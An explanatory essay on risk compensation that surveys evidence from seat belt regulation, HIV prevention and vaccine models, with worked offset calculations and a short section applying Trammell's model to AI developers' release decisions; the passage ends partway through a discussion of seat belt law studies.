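# Risk compensation: the evidence from seat belts, HIV prevention and vaccination, and what it implies for AI safety

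## What risk compensation is and how its size is measured

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk because a safety measure has made doing so less dangerous. A driver with better brakes may go faster in the rain, for example, which offsets some of the protection the brakes provide. In a lecture to injury researchers, James Hedlund described people who "use up" the additional safety through riskier actions. Economists also call this the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, whose 1975 study of American car safety rules found no fall in total road deaths. Risk compensation is a weaker idea than risk homeostasis, the theory that people restore a fixed level of risk, because it requires only a response of some size.

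The economist David Henderson described an everyday example of risk compensation on the website Econlib in 2023. He was driving his family at 65 to 70 miles an hour when his daughter, about seven, asked to undo her seat belt to reach a book in the back. He and his wife agreed, and he slowed to 55 and watched the road more closely. The example shows risk compensation because he drove faster when she was wearing her belt.

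Henderson also points out that the definition is silent on how large the response will be, and size is where most of the disagreement lies. Peltzman told an interviewer, in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, that his critics accept the basic theory of an offsetting response and dispute its magnitude in particular cases. (He also thinks people should wear seat belts.)

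### The forms it takes

People can spend added safety in at least four ways:

- They do the activity more dangerously. The traffic researcher Leonard Evans describes a test of this in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a book chapter on the Science Serving Society site. Drivers in a stationary car chose the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming one, and the experimenters varied how fast the drivers' own car could accelerate. The quicker setting gave them an extra half second of safety margin. They accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three quarters of it.
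- They do it more often. Energy economists study a close relative of this, the rebound effect, which Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, introduce with the owner of a more fuel-efficient car who drives more.
- They drop other precautions. Male circumcision lowers a man's risk of catching HIV, and Kalichman, Eaton and Pinkerton (2007), in *Circumcision for HIV Prevention*, worried that circumcised men would use condoms less, as well as take more partners. The same concern arose early in the covid-19 pandemic, as *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* recounts: people in masks might wash their hands less or stand closer together.
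- They start an activity they used to avoid. The economist Philip Trammell gives the example of flying in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024). If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, no one would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

A study that follows only people who already do an activity will miss those who take it up later, and a study that records only driving speed will miss any increase in miles driven. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor list another route to compensation, "mode migration", in which people switch from one way of doing something to another. They add that their list of routes had little empirical support at the time.

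Researchers differ on whether dropping a precaution counts as risk compensation. If safety work by outsiders leads a company to do less of its own, Trammell calls that "crowding out", and he reserves "risk compensation" for more dangerous use of the technology. Health researchers mostly don't make this distinction. Their wider definition is more practical for working out how much protection remains, because a dropped precaution raises the danger whatever it is called.

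### The offset fraction

Suppose engineers expect a new device to cut yearly deaths from 1,000 to 600 if nobody changes how they behave. After it comes in, 700 people die. The device should have saved 400 lives and it saved 300, so changed behaviour cancelled 100 of the 400. The offset fraction is 100/400, or 25 per cent. In general:

offset fraction = (expected reduction − actual reduction) / expected reduction

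With the same expected fall to 600, other death counts give these results:

| Deaths observed | Lives saved | Offset fraction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 450 | −12.5% | People became more careful |
| 600 | 400 | 0% | No offset |
| 700 | 300 | 25% | Partial offset |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100% | Full offset |
| 1,100 | −100 | 125% | The measure backfires |

Evans writes the same relation as actual change = (1 + f) × expected change. His f is the offset fraction with its sign reversed, so the 25 per cent case has f = −0.25. He dislikes the term "risk compensation" and prefers "human behavior feedback", partly because the usual name implies a mechanism that nobody has demonstrated and because people respond in more ways than it suggests, including by taking more care.

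Evans puts a five-year study of painted pedestrian crossings at the other end of that range. Cars hit 177 people at 400 painted crossings and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, which explains part of the gap, but the painted ones still had about twice as many casualties per user. He thinks the paint made pedestrians feel safer than drivers' behavior justified.

The projected effect of an HIV vaccine can depend heavily on what a model assumes about behaviour. In *Modeling HIV Vaccines in Brazil*, a vaccine of low efficacy cuts new infections by 73 per cent if behaviour stays the same, and by 42 per cent if vaccinated people gradually use condoms less. The change in behaviour therefore offsets 31 of the 73 percentage points, which is also about 42 per cent. In a more pessimistic scenario, half of the vaccinated people at medium and high risk stop using condoms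 at once, and infections rise by 8.5 per cent. The model assumes these changes in behaviour and does not estimate how likely they are.

The fraction is only as accurate as the expected figure, which researchers cannot observe directly and must estimate from crash tests, laboratory results or past trends. Suppose that, even if drivers had not changed their behaviour, the device in the first example could only have reduced deaths to 700 instead of the expected 600. The "offset" of 25 per cent would then reflect an error in the engineers' estimate and not a change in driving.

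### How much riskier behaviour must become

A second calculation starts from the behaviour. Kahn, Marseille and Auvert (2006), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in a South African Setting*, used this formula:

net protection = 1 − (1 − protection) × (1 + extra risk)

A South African trial found that circumcision cut men's risk of HIV infection by 60 per cent, which leaves 0.4 of the original risk. If the men's behaviour then becomes 20 per cent riskier, the remaining risk is 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48, and net protection falls from 60 to 52 per cent. Men in the trial's circumcised group reported 18 per cent more sexual contacts than the others. Kahn and colleagues assumed that behaviour would become 25 per cent riskier in an ordinary programme, which would reduce net protection to 50 per cent and so offset one sixth of the original benefit.

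For a full offset the two factors must multiply to 1, so behaviour has to become 1/(1 − protection) times as risky as before. If a measure removes 40 per cent of the risk, that is 1/0.6, or 1.67 times. If it removes 90 per cent, it is 1/0.1, or 10 times. The device in the worked example removes 40 per cent, and behaviour only one sixth riskier is enough to produce its 25 per cent offset. The same change in behaviour would cancel less than 2 per cent of the benefit of a measure that removes 90 per cent. So a visible change in conduct matters much more for a weak measure than for a strong one. (The multiplication assumes that the extra risks are of the same kind as the old ones and that the measure works equally well against them. It also becomes less accurate where infection is very common.)

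People who drop a precaution can lose only the protection it gave them, which limits the damage. In *When are declines in condom use while using PrEP a concern?*, Grant, Mukandavire and colleagues (2017) modelled this for female sex workers in Johannesburg. PrEP, or pre-exposure prophylaxis, is medicine that people without HIV take to avoid infection. The model assumes that condoms remove 85 per cent of the risk when used, so a woman who uses them half the time has 42.5 per cent protection. If PrEP gives her 65 per cent, she could stop using condoms entirely and still be safer than before. But if a woman uses condoms 90 per cent of the time and takes PrEP so irregularly that it gives her only 35 per cent protection, a fall of about 17 per cent in her condom use would cancel the gain from PrEP.

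### Three questions that studies often run together

Claims about large or small compensation can answer any of these questions:

- Did behaviour change?
- How much of the benefit that the measure was meant to bring did the change cancel?
- Did harm rise elsewhere, either in outcomes the measure does not prevent or among other people?

The answers can differ for the same measure. In *Give PrEP a chance*, Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019) criticise HIV researchers for reporting lower condom use among people on PrEP as risk compensation. They say the proper test is whether PrEP prevents less HIV. They found no evidence that changed behaviour had undermined any earlier HIV prevention method, and they argue that the field should drop the concept. Their test is right for the offset fraction but too narrow for judging the whole effect, because PrEP does not prevent syphilis. A user who stops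 using condoms can be well protected from HIV and still catch syphilis. Syphilis here is an unprotected outcome, meaning a harm that the measure does not prevent but the changed behaviour can cause.

Risk compensation can also kill people who never had the protection, such as a pedestrian hit by a safer car. Effects on other people are easy to leave out of a calculation. In a 2007 reply to their critics, also titled *Circumcision for HIV Prevention*, Kahn and colleagues acknowledged that their model had ignored riskier behaviour by circumcised men who already had HIV. Including it would have lowered the estimated benefit.

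Riskier habits can also spread to people the measure never reached. *Impact of Male Circumcision on the HIV Epidemic in Papua New Guinea* models a programme that would prevent 11,200 infections. If the newly circumcised men use condoms less, the programme loses about a tenth of that benefit for each drop of 10 percentage points. If condom use also drops by 10 per cent among men with older, traditional foreskin cuts, the country ends up with 4,120 more infections than it would have had without the programme, an offset of about 137 per cent.

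Whether risk compensation is large therefore has to be judged separately for behaviour, for the targeted benefit and for harm elsewhere. Even together, these three judgements omit some costs and benefits. For example, Henderson objected to Peltzman at the time that driving faster benefits the driver, if only by saving time.

### Why the numbers can mislead

Selection is a difference between users and non-users that existed before anyone used the measure. German insurers found that cars with anti-lock brakes crashed more often than similar cars without them. The brakes may have made drivers bolder, but Evans notes that riskier drivers may have chosen to buy them. Selection can also hide compensation. If the most careful people adopt a measure first, they may take more risks than before and still have few accidents. Comparing the same people before and after they adopt the measure helps separate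 selection from compensation, and so does assigning the measure at random.

Detection bias occurs when more testing makes a disease seem more common. People on PrEP have regular check-ups, often with swabs from several parts of the body. Rojas Castro and colleagues think this partly explains why clinics find higher rates of sexually transmitted infections among them. Road statistics have a similar weakness. In one Nigerian state, recorded motorcyclist deaths rose from 5 to 18 in the two years after a helmet law. Evans doubted the result, partly because more complete record-keeping could produce the same rise.

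Studies can underestimate or overestimate risk compensation because of timing. People may need months or years to notice that something has become safer and to adjust, so an early study can find a benefit that later shrinks. A change that began before the safety measure cannot be a response to it. For example, sexually transmitted infections were already rising around the world before PrEP.

Statistical power, a study's ability to detect an effect of a given size, also matters. Suppose 640 people die in the device example, where 600 deaths were expected. Chance can move a count of that size by about 50 in either direction, so the plausible range runs from 590 to 690. Because that range includes 600, a researcher would report "no significant effect" of changed behaviour. But the range also includes 690, which would mean an offset of 22.5 per cent. In a place a tenth the size, with 60 deaths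 expected and 64 observed, the range is roughly 48 to 80, and the same "no significant effect" is compatible with an offset of half. Evans points out that nobody can show that an effect is zero, only that it is smaller than some value, so readers of a null result need to know that value.

For example, Rojas Castro and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of whether people with HIV have more sexually transmitted infections once they are on treatment. The odds were 42 per cent lower among treated people, with a range from 67 per cent lower to 1 per cent higher. This result is not statistically significant by the usual convention, but it is fairly good evidence against a large rise and quite compatible with a large fall.

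### Why people ask the question about AI

A developer that trusts its safeguards might release an AI system sooner, to more people, or in a more capable version than it otherwise would. Trammell's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. By making models more reliable, it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more powerful ones. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies the lessons of past technological disasters to AI, compares AI safety features to seat belts and warns that they can lead operators to take more risks. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a tool for exploring such effects, says that compensation usually reduces the benefit of a safety technology but does not eliminate it.

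These are reasons to look for risk compensation, but they don't measure its size. Trammell said he did not know whether the effect would be large or small for AI. One reader of *Notes on risk compensation* replied that it depends on restraint, meaning how much developers hold back because of danger. A company that is already going as fast as it can cannot speed up when its systems become safer. In 2024, Trammell guessed that there was not much restraint yet, but that there was a good chance this would change as systems became more capable and more dangerous.

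## What theory predicts about partial, full and more than full compensation

Peltzman treated driving as a choice between safety and what he called "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and anything else that requires a driver to accept more danger. A safer car lets the driver have the same intensity at less risk, more intensity at the same risk, or some of each. The choice depends on the driver's preferences, so economists who agree on the reasoning can still predict anything from a small offset to a backfire.

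The idea is older than Peltzman's paper. Lave and Weber suggested it in 1970. According to a passage from the late 1930s, quoted in Evans's chapter on Science Serving Society, a driver with better brakes soon learns his new stopping distance and then allows only the same relative margin as before.

### Protection as a price cut

LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter of an economics textbook, builds a small model from Peltzman's description. The car's safety features determine how much intensity a driver gets for each unit of risk:

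driving intensity = safety features × accident risk

The driver then tries to make this as large as possible:

satisfaction = (1 − accident risk) × driving intensity

With safety features at 1, the driver's best choice is an intensity of 0.5 and an accident risk of 50 per cent. (The textbook uses unrealistically high risks to keep the graphs readable.) If the safety features double, he does best by doubling his intensity to 1, which leaves the risk at 50 per cent. An engineer who assumed unchanged driving would have expected the risk to halve to 25 per cent, so the offset is full.

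Two effects cancel here. Driving intensity now adds less risk than before, so the driver chooses more of it and accepts more risk in exchange. He is also better off overall, and he uses some of that gain to be safer. If the second effect were stronger, part of the protection would remain.

The exact cancellation comes from the formula. Putting the first equation into the second gives satisfaction = S × risk × (1 − risk), where S stands for the safety features. A higher S raises satisfaction at every level of risk but doesn't change the best level, which stays at 50 per cent. The cancellation is no longer exact if, for example, traffic prevents anyone from driving at an intensity above 0.7. After the safety features double, the driver then speeds up only to 0.7, at a risk of 35 per cent. The engineer expected risk to fall by 25 percentage points, but it falls by 15, so the driver's response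 offsets 40 per cent of the expected reduction. According to the textbook, the size of the offset can only be determined from data.

Economists often defend the direction of the effect with a suggestion from Armen Alchian, repeated in LibreTexts, that mounting a spear on every steering wheel, pointed at the driver's heart, would greatly reduce tailgating. That prediction is hard to dispute, but it is little help in estimating the size of the effect, because a spear is far more noticeable and dangerous than most of what regulators add to cars or take away.

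Peltzman gave Chicago Booth Review a more general reason to expect some response. He said regulation stops people doing what they want without removing their incentive to do it. His account of what drivers want is easier to challenge. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* describes it as saying that drivers with more crash protection take more risks to save time, which they can use to earn more. The critique finds no empirical support for the theory. But the choice model doesn't need this particular motive, because any benefit from faster or less attentive driving would produce the same trade-off.

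### Wilde's risk homeostasis

Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim. Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, argued that the accident rate ultimately depends on one factor, the "target level of risk" in the population. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), from the International Labour Organization's reference work on workplace safety, compares the process to a thermostat:

1. People have a level of risk they are willing to accept, which depends on the costs and benefits they expect from careful and from risky behaviour.
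2. They compare it with the danger they perceive.
3. If things seem safer than the target, they take more risk, and if things seem more dangerous, they take less.
4. Their combined actions produce an accident rate. People become aware of it after a delay, and the comparison starts again.

On this theory, better roads or equipment should reduce accidents only temporarily, as opening a window cools a heated room only until the heating responds. Rewards for accident-free work could have a lasting effect because they change how much risk people want to take, like resetting the thermostat.

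The encyclopaedia illustrates the theory with an imaginary cigarette that is half as deadly as the present kind. Smokers respond by smoking twice as many, fewer of them quit and more people start, so deaths from smoking rise. This is ordinary risk compensation, strong enough to backfire. Under homeostasis, people then cut down on other unhealthy habits, so the total death rate from how people live stays about the same. This makes the theory hard to check, because a rise or fall in deaths from one activity may be offset anywhere else in people's lives.

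The case for the theory in *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, by Wilde, Robertson and Pless, draws on countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Accidents fell at first, and the ILO Encyclopaedia reports that in Sweden and Iceland they returned to the earlier trend once road users found that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. This is good evidence that people respond to perceived danger, but it doesn't show that they aim for a fixed level of risk. Peltzman's driver would also slow down while he thought the roads were unusually dangerous and speed up again afterwards.

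### Objections to homeostasis

In *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, O'Neill and Williams, two researchers at the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, object that a thermostat sends a signal to a furnace, but drivers receive no comparable signal telling them what the national accident rate is or how to correct it. Peltzman's theory avoids this problem because it requires drivers to know only their own car and their own risk.

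Wilde pointed out that American road deaths per head showed no clear trend between 1927 and 1987, although deaths per kilometre fell by a factor of about nine. O'Neill and Williams reply that deaths per head fell 26 per cent between 1966 and 1987 and a further 18 per cent by the time they wrote, or about 39 per cent in all. Wilde's preference for a rate per head is reasonable if the aim is fewer deaths, because people can cancel the gain from safer roads by travelling further. But people also travel further because they are richer or live further from work, so a flat rate per head is weak evidence that safety caused the extra travel.

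Their most useful point is that a safety measure is more likely to change how people drive if they notice it. Better brakes, headlights and handling give the driver immediate feedback and may lead to higher speeds. Airbags and signposts that break on impact do nothing until a crash, and many drivers don't know they are there, so O'Neill and Williams expect no change in driving. A Finnish study described in the ILO Encyclopaedia fits this distinction. Researchers put reflector posts, which are obvious to any driver, along 548 kilometres of randomly selected road and left 586 kilometres without them. Drivers on the roads with posts went faster in the dark, and there was no sign of fewer accidents per kilometre.

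John Adams thinks people often underestimate compensation, but in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation* he calls the theory "plausible but untestable", because nobody can measure target levels of risk and no index covers every kind of accident loss. The ILO article, for example, reports no downward trend in road deaths per head once the analysis allows for periods of high unemployment, when people's target risk is supposedly lower. That may be true, but if researchers can infer the target only from circumstances and accidents, a defender of the theory can explain any lasting fall in accidents by saying that the target fell.

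Delay also makes the theory harder to refute. Hoyes and colleagues, whose own experiment favoured it, acknowledge that people's first adjustment may be too small, exactly right or too large, so any short-term result is compatible with homeostasis. They add that studies of accidents before and after a safety measure can test only half of the theory. Such studies can show what happens when danger changes, but not whether people have a target level of risk or whether incentives change it.

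The strict version is therefore wrong if the American fall in deaths per head counts as evidence against it, and too flexible to test if it doesn't. This leaves the more modest idea that people respond to the danger they perceive, often after a delay.

### Trammell's model

Homeostasis takes a full offset for granted. Trammell instead derives the size of the offset from what the decision-maker wants, and the same equations can produce a partial offset, a full one or a backfire. His example is an AI developer deciding how powerful a system to release, but he notes that the formula fits anyone who deploys something that might go badly wrong. It has four quantities:

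- S is the amount of safety work, which other people have already done.
- C is the level of the risky activity, for example how capable the system is or how widely the developer deploys it. C = 0 is the most that anyone can do with no risk at all.
- P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe.
- k is the value of going without the activity, on a scale where catastrophe counts as zero.

Trammell measures C in units of benefit, so one more unit of C is simply whatever increase makes the developer one unit better off. If nothing goes wrong, the payoff is C + k. He assumes that survival follows this formula:

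P = exp(−C/S)

More activity lowers survival and more safety work raises it. The developer's expected payoff is the probability of survival times the payoff from surviving:

expected payoff = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

To find the best C, take the derivative with respect to C and set it to zero:

exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0

The exponential is never zero, so the bracket must be. That gives C + k = S, or:

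C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, the developer does best at C = 0 and survival is certain. Otherwise, putting the best C back into the survival formula gives:

P = exp(−(S − k)/S) = exp(−1 + k/S)

The effect of safety work on survival now depends on the sign of k. If k is zero, survival is exp(−1), or about 0.37, regardless of the amount of safety work, so the offset is full. If k is positive, k/S shrinks as S grows, so more safety work lowers survival. If k is negative, more safety work raises survival, but by less than it would if the developer did not respond.

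With k = 1, raising S from 2 to 4 leads the developer to raise C from 1 to 3. The risk of catastrophe rises from 39 to 53 per cent, whereas it would have fallen to 22 per cent had C stayed at 1. The increase in C therefore offsets about 178 per cent of the reduction in risk that raising S alone would have produced. The developer has made no mistake by its own standards, because its expected payoff has risen from 1.21 to 1.89.

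The reason is again that raising S makes each increase in C less dangerous. Doubling S lets the developer double C with no change in survival. But under the rule C + k = S, C + k must also double, and because k is fixed, C must more than double. In the example it triples.

The result also depends on who moves first. If the developer commits to C before others do their safety work, it can't respond to that work, and all of the protection remains. Trammell thinks real situations lie between these cases, because people adjust to one another's work, but not immediately.

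### When safety work backfires

Trammell made one assumption that he considers unrealistic, which is that C can rise without limit. Suppose instead that nobody gains anything from going beyond C = 3, with k still at 1:

| Safety work (S) | C without a ceiling | Survival | C with a ceiling of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
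| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

With the ceiling, survival falls until C reaches 3 and then recovers, because further safety work no longer leads to more risk-taking. Trammell thinks aviation followed this path, with early improvements getting people to fly and later ones making each flight much safer. A real ceiling would be less abrupt than the one in the table. He expects that making planes 1 per cent safer would still increase pilots' carelessness or the number of miles flown, but by much less than 1 per cent.

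A backfire therefore requires two conditions. First, going without the activity must be better than the catastrophe, so that k is positive. This is true of most activities, but not of a risky treatment for a patient who will certainly die without it. Second, danger must be keeping the activity far below its ceiling.

Trammell compares heroin with alcohol, which kills more people. Heroin is apparently more enjoyable, so he attributes its rarity to its danger. If heroin were as safe as alcohol, he thinks more people might eventually use it than now drink, and more might die from it than now die from alcohol. The law and social disapproval also deter people from using heroin, so danger may explain less of its rarity than he supposes. Airline passengers are at the opposite extreme, because even the most reckless flying could offer them little beyond a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes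 saved. Motor racing should be closer to heroin, because a little more speed can win a race.

The effect also depends on where safety work helps most. In the formula, it helps more at high levels of activity than at low ones, which is why it encourages more activity. A measure that made moderate use much safer and extreme use no safer would instead give people a reason to stay moderate. Trammell argues that real safety work must follow the formula's pattern over at least some range, because it has nothing to improve where there is no danger. Safety work can also be fully offset without the exponential. If survival is 1 − C²/S and k is zero, the best C leaves survival at two thirds whatever S is.

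Trammell still expects most offsets to be partial. He observes that studies of safety efforts usually find some benefit. One explanation is that the conditions for a backfire are often not met, especially the one about restraint. Another is that people take time to respond, and they are safer until they do.

### Misjudging how safe something is

People respond to how safe they think they are, and they may be wrong. In Trammell's model, whether overconfidence makes compensation worse depends on the kind of error.

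If the developer always believes that twice as much safety work has been done as really has, it chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1, survival is 0.22 when S is 2 and 0.17 when S is 4. Overconfidence makes survival much less likely at both levels of safety work, but doubling the safety work still cuts survival by 22 per cent, the same proportion as for a developer who judges correctly.

The response changes when people misjudge how much an improvement achieves. If the developer acts as though safety were S², it thinks doubling S makes things four times as safe. It then raises C from 3 to 15 when S goes from 2 to 4, and survival falls from 0.22 to 0.02. The opposite error protects people. A developer that acts as though safety were only the square root of S raises C from 1 to 3 when S goes from 4 to 16, and survival rises from 0.78 to 0.83. Without the error, survival would have fallen from 0.47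 to 0.39.

This gives a formal reason for the contrast O'Neill and Williams drew between brakes and airbags. A measure that people underrate or don't notice keeps more of its benefit than one they overrate.

### Infection, where one person's caution protects others

In the models above, each person's danger depends on his own choices, but with an infectious disease it also depends on how careful everyone else is. A person who avoids infection also protects his partners, but he may give little weight to that when he decides how much risk to take.

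Eduard Talamàs and Rakesh Vohra (2020), in *Free and Perfectly Safe but Only Partially Effective Vaccines Can Harm Everyone*, show that the consequences can be worse than a rise in infections. Everyone can end up worse off, even after counting the pleasure they get from the extra contacts. Some invented figures illustrate how. Each person chooses between few contacts and many, and a vaccine halves every risk of infection:

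| Person's own choice | Risk if others have few contacts | Risk if others have many |
|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated, few contacts | 2% | 45% |
| Unvaccinated, many contacts | 20% | 60% |
| Vaccinated, few contacts | 1% | 22.5% |
| Vaccinated, many contacts | 10% | 30% |

Suppose people think having many contacts is worth up to 12 extra percentage points of risk. Without the vaccine, many contacts add 18 or 15 points, depending on what others do, so everyone has few and 2 per cent become infected. With the vaccine, many contacts add only 9 or 7.5 points, so everyone has many and 30 per cent become infected. Each person has gained something they value at 12 points of risk, but their risk has risen by 28 points. A person can't avoid most of that increase by being careful alone, because even one partner is now a link to many other people.

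In standard models, this process is limited because people hold back when others' risk-taking makes each additional contact more dangerous. In Talamàs and Vohra's model, people choose their partners, and one person's risky contacts can instead make others more willing to add their own. Their result proves that such harm is possible but does not estimate how often it occurs. It also depends on the vaccine being weak. If the vaccine in the table removed 95 per cent of the risk, only 3 per cent of people would become infected when everyone had many contacts, and everyone would be better off than before.

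Michael Kremer (1996), in *Integrating Behavioral Choice into Epidemiological Models of AIDS*, found a reason why some people might respond in the opposite direction. If each partner carries a chance x of infection and a person has n other partners, one more partner adds this much risk:

added risk = x × (1 − x)ⁿ

The last part of the formula is the chance that the other partners have not already infected him. Suppose a protective measure halves x from 10 to 5 per cent. For someone with two other partners, the added risk falls from 8.1 to 4.5 per cent, which makes another partner more attractive. For someone with thirty, it rises from 0.4 to 1.1 per cent. Without the measure, he was so likely to become infected anyway that one more partner added little risk. The measure gives him a better chance of staying uninfected, which another partner would reduce. Kremer called the attitude of such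 people fatalistic.

The outcome therefore depends on who changes their behaviour as well as how much. Kremer pointed out that when fear of HIV leads mainly cautious people to withdraw, the remaining partners are riskier on average, which can raise infections further. By the same logic, protection that draws cautious people back makes the average partner safer. Infections could therefore rise or fall when the average number of partners rises.

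### Predictions that data can test

These theories disagree about what should happen after a safety measure arrives, and several of the disagreements concern things that researchers can observe:

- If Peltzman is right, crashes should become more frequent but less deadly for people in cars, and pedestrians and cyclists should be hurt more often. Fewer deaths in cars with no additional harm outside them would suggest that compensation is small.
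- If homeostasis is right, losses per head or per hour should return to their old level unless people's incentives change.
- If perception drives the response, conspicuous measures should change behaviour more than hidden ones that protect equally well.
- If restraint determines the size, offsets should be large where danger deters many people or where a little extra risk pays well, and small where people already do nearly all they want.
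- If people adjust slowly, the benefit should be greatest at the start and then shrink.
- With infections, weak protection should be more likely to backfire than strong protection, and the damage should also reach people who never had the measure.

A fair test also has to focus on the people whom the measure makes safer. *Methodological issues in testing the hypothesis of risk compensation* (1997) notes that not everyone subject to a safety measure will necessarily compensate for it. A driver who always wore a seat belt gains no protection from a law that requires one, so he has nothing to compensate for. If nine drivers in ten already wore belts, a 10 per cent increase in speed among the rest would raise the average by only about 1 per cent, and a study of all drivers could easily miss it.

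## Seat belt laws and traffic deaths in national and state statistics

Peltzman's 1975 study depended on a forecast of how many Americans would have died on the roads if the government had not regulated car design. The rules began in 1966. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for every occupant, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. Carmakers had to fit the belts, but no American state required people to wear them until December 1984.

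### Peltzman's forecast

The method had three steps:

1. Estimate from the years before regulation how the death rate moved with economic and other conditions.
2. Use that relationship to predict the death rate for the years after the rules came in.
3. Compare the prediction with the actual deaths. If fewer people died than predicted, the difference is the benefit of regulation.

Peltzman told Chicago Booth Review that his research assistant did this calculation and could not find any benefit. According to the Cato Institute, supporters of the belt standards had predicted that the death rate of car occupants would fall by 10 to 25 per cent by 1972.

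If the devices protected people in a crash but deaths were no lower than the forecast, there must have been more crashes. Peltzman concluded that there were more crashes and that the average crash had become less harmful.

Accounts differ on who died in the extra crashes. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile of Peltzman, reported that driver deaths had dropped, while accidents and pedestrian injuries had risen far above what might have been expected. That would mean regulation shifted harm from people inside cars to people outside them. In his later interview, Peltzman said that the number of driver deaths was unaffected, which would mean drivers cancelled out their own protection by taking more risks. In both accounts, total deaths don't fall, so the offset is about 100 per cent.

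Peltzman's wording at the time was more cautious than that figure suggests. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), a version of the same argument, he called the evidence broadly consistent with "some increase" in driver risk-taking.

The conclusion depends heavily on the forecast of what the death rate would have been without the rules. American road deaths per mile fell by about 3 per cent a year for most of the twentieth century. If they kept falling at that rate for six years after the rules took effect, the total decline would be 17 per cent, and a forecaster who extended the old trend would find no benefit. But if the decline would have slowed to 2 per cent a year without the rules, the rate would have fallen by only 11 per cent, and the rules prevented about 6 per cent of deaths. An error of one percentage point in the yearly trend could therefore hide more than half of the smallest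 gain that supporters had predicted.

### What the critics found

H. C. Joksch rebuilt Peltzman's equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. His critique appears with Peltzman's reply in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976). Joksch thought Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. For important factors, Peltzman's comparison between places also gave different results from his comparison over time.

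Leon Robertson argued in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* that Peltzman had ignored data showing that the safety standards worked. His later study, *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981), used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978. After adjusting for vehicle type and age, he estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more.

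That last result is weaker evidence against compensation than it looks. Dual brakes can save pedestrians as well as drivers, so they could have hidden some increase in careless driving. People who buy newer cars may also drive differently from people who keep old ones, and Robertson could only partly allow for this.

Other researchers kept Peltzman's general approach and changed the data or the equations:

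- Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, found that reasonable changes to his model overturned the result. Their own analysis credited the standards with saving tens of thousands of lives in the 1970s.
- Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model on richer data and found little or no offset.
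- Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, did find some offset in national figures over time, but concluded that the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it.

Crandall and Graham's finding fits a partial offset and, if their model is right, rules out anything like Peltzman's full one.

Peltzman has since called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it today to redo it. He also complained that people had taken him to be against seat belts. The study is a poor guide to what happens when people start wearing belts, because few Americans did. *Estimating the Impact of Seat Belt Use on Traffic Fatalities* (Sen and Mizzen, 2007) reports that only about 10 per cent wore them as late as 1983. If one person in ten wears a belt that halves the risk of death, deaths fall by only 5 per cent. A prediction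 that belts would reduce deaths by much more would therefore have been wrong even if nobody drove differently.

### Laws that made people wear belts

Belt laws provide a better test than the design rules for two reasons. States passed them in different years, so researchers can compare states that had a law with those that did not yet have one. Belts also don't protect pedestrians, so if belt laws raise pedestrian deaths, riskier driving is an obvious possible cause.

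William Evans (not the traffic researcher Leonard Evans) and John Graham made an early comparison of this kind in 1991, using deaths in all 50 states from 1975 to 1987. They found that the laws had reduced deaths among car occupants by about as much as engineers would predict. The reduction was largest in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. They also found weak evidence of more deaths among some groups of road users outside cars, but judged this increase small compared with the number of lives saved. Because the first law was so recent, they warned that drivers might need several more years to finish adjusting.

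Later summaries make their result sound firmer than it was. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, list it among studies that found a significant rise in non-occupant deaths. The other studies in their review had mixed results. One by Peter Asch and colleagues on New Jersey's law found fewer deaths per accident but more accidents, the pattern Peltzman described. Accident counts are unreliable, however, because the police never hear of many minor crashes.

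A few studies found that seat belts were associated with more deaths, even among the people wearing them. Calkins and Zlatoper compared states in 1988 and 1997 in *The effects of mandatory seat belt laws on motor vehicle fatalities*. According to Sen and Mizzen's summary, they found more deaths both inside and outside cars where there was a belt law. Garbacz, who had found little or no offset in 1985, reported similar associations with belt use in some of his papers from the early 1990s.

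Taken literally, these results mean an offset of more than 100 per cent. More likely, the causation runs the other way. People have more reason to buckle up where roads are dangerous, and a state has more reason to promote belts when deaths are rising. Either response would make belts appear to increase deaths.

### How Cohen and Einav dealt with reverse causation

Cohen and Einav collected figures on seat belt use in each state from 1983 to 1997, mostly from roadside observers. This let them estimate separately how a law affected belt use and how belt use affected deaths.

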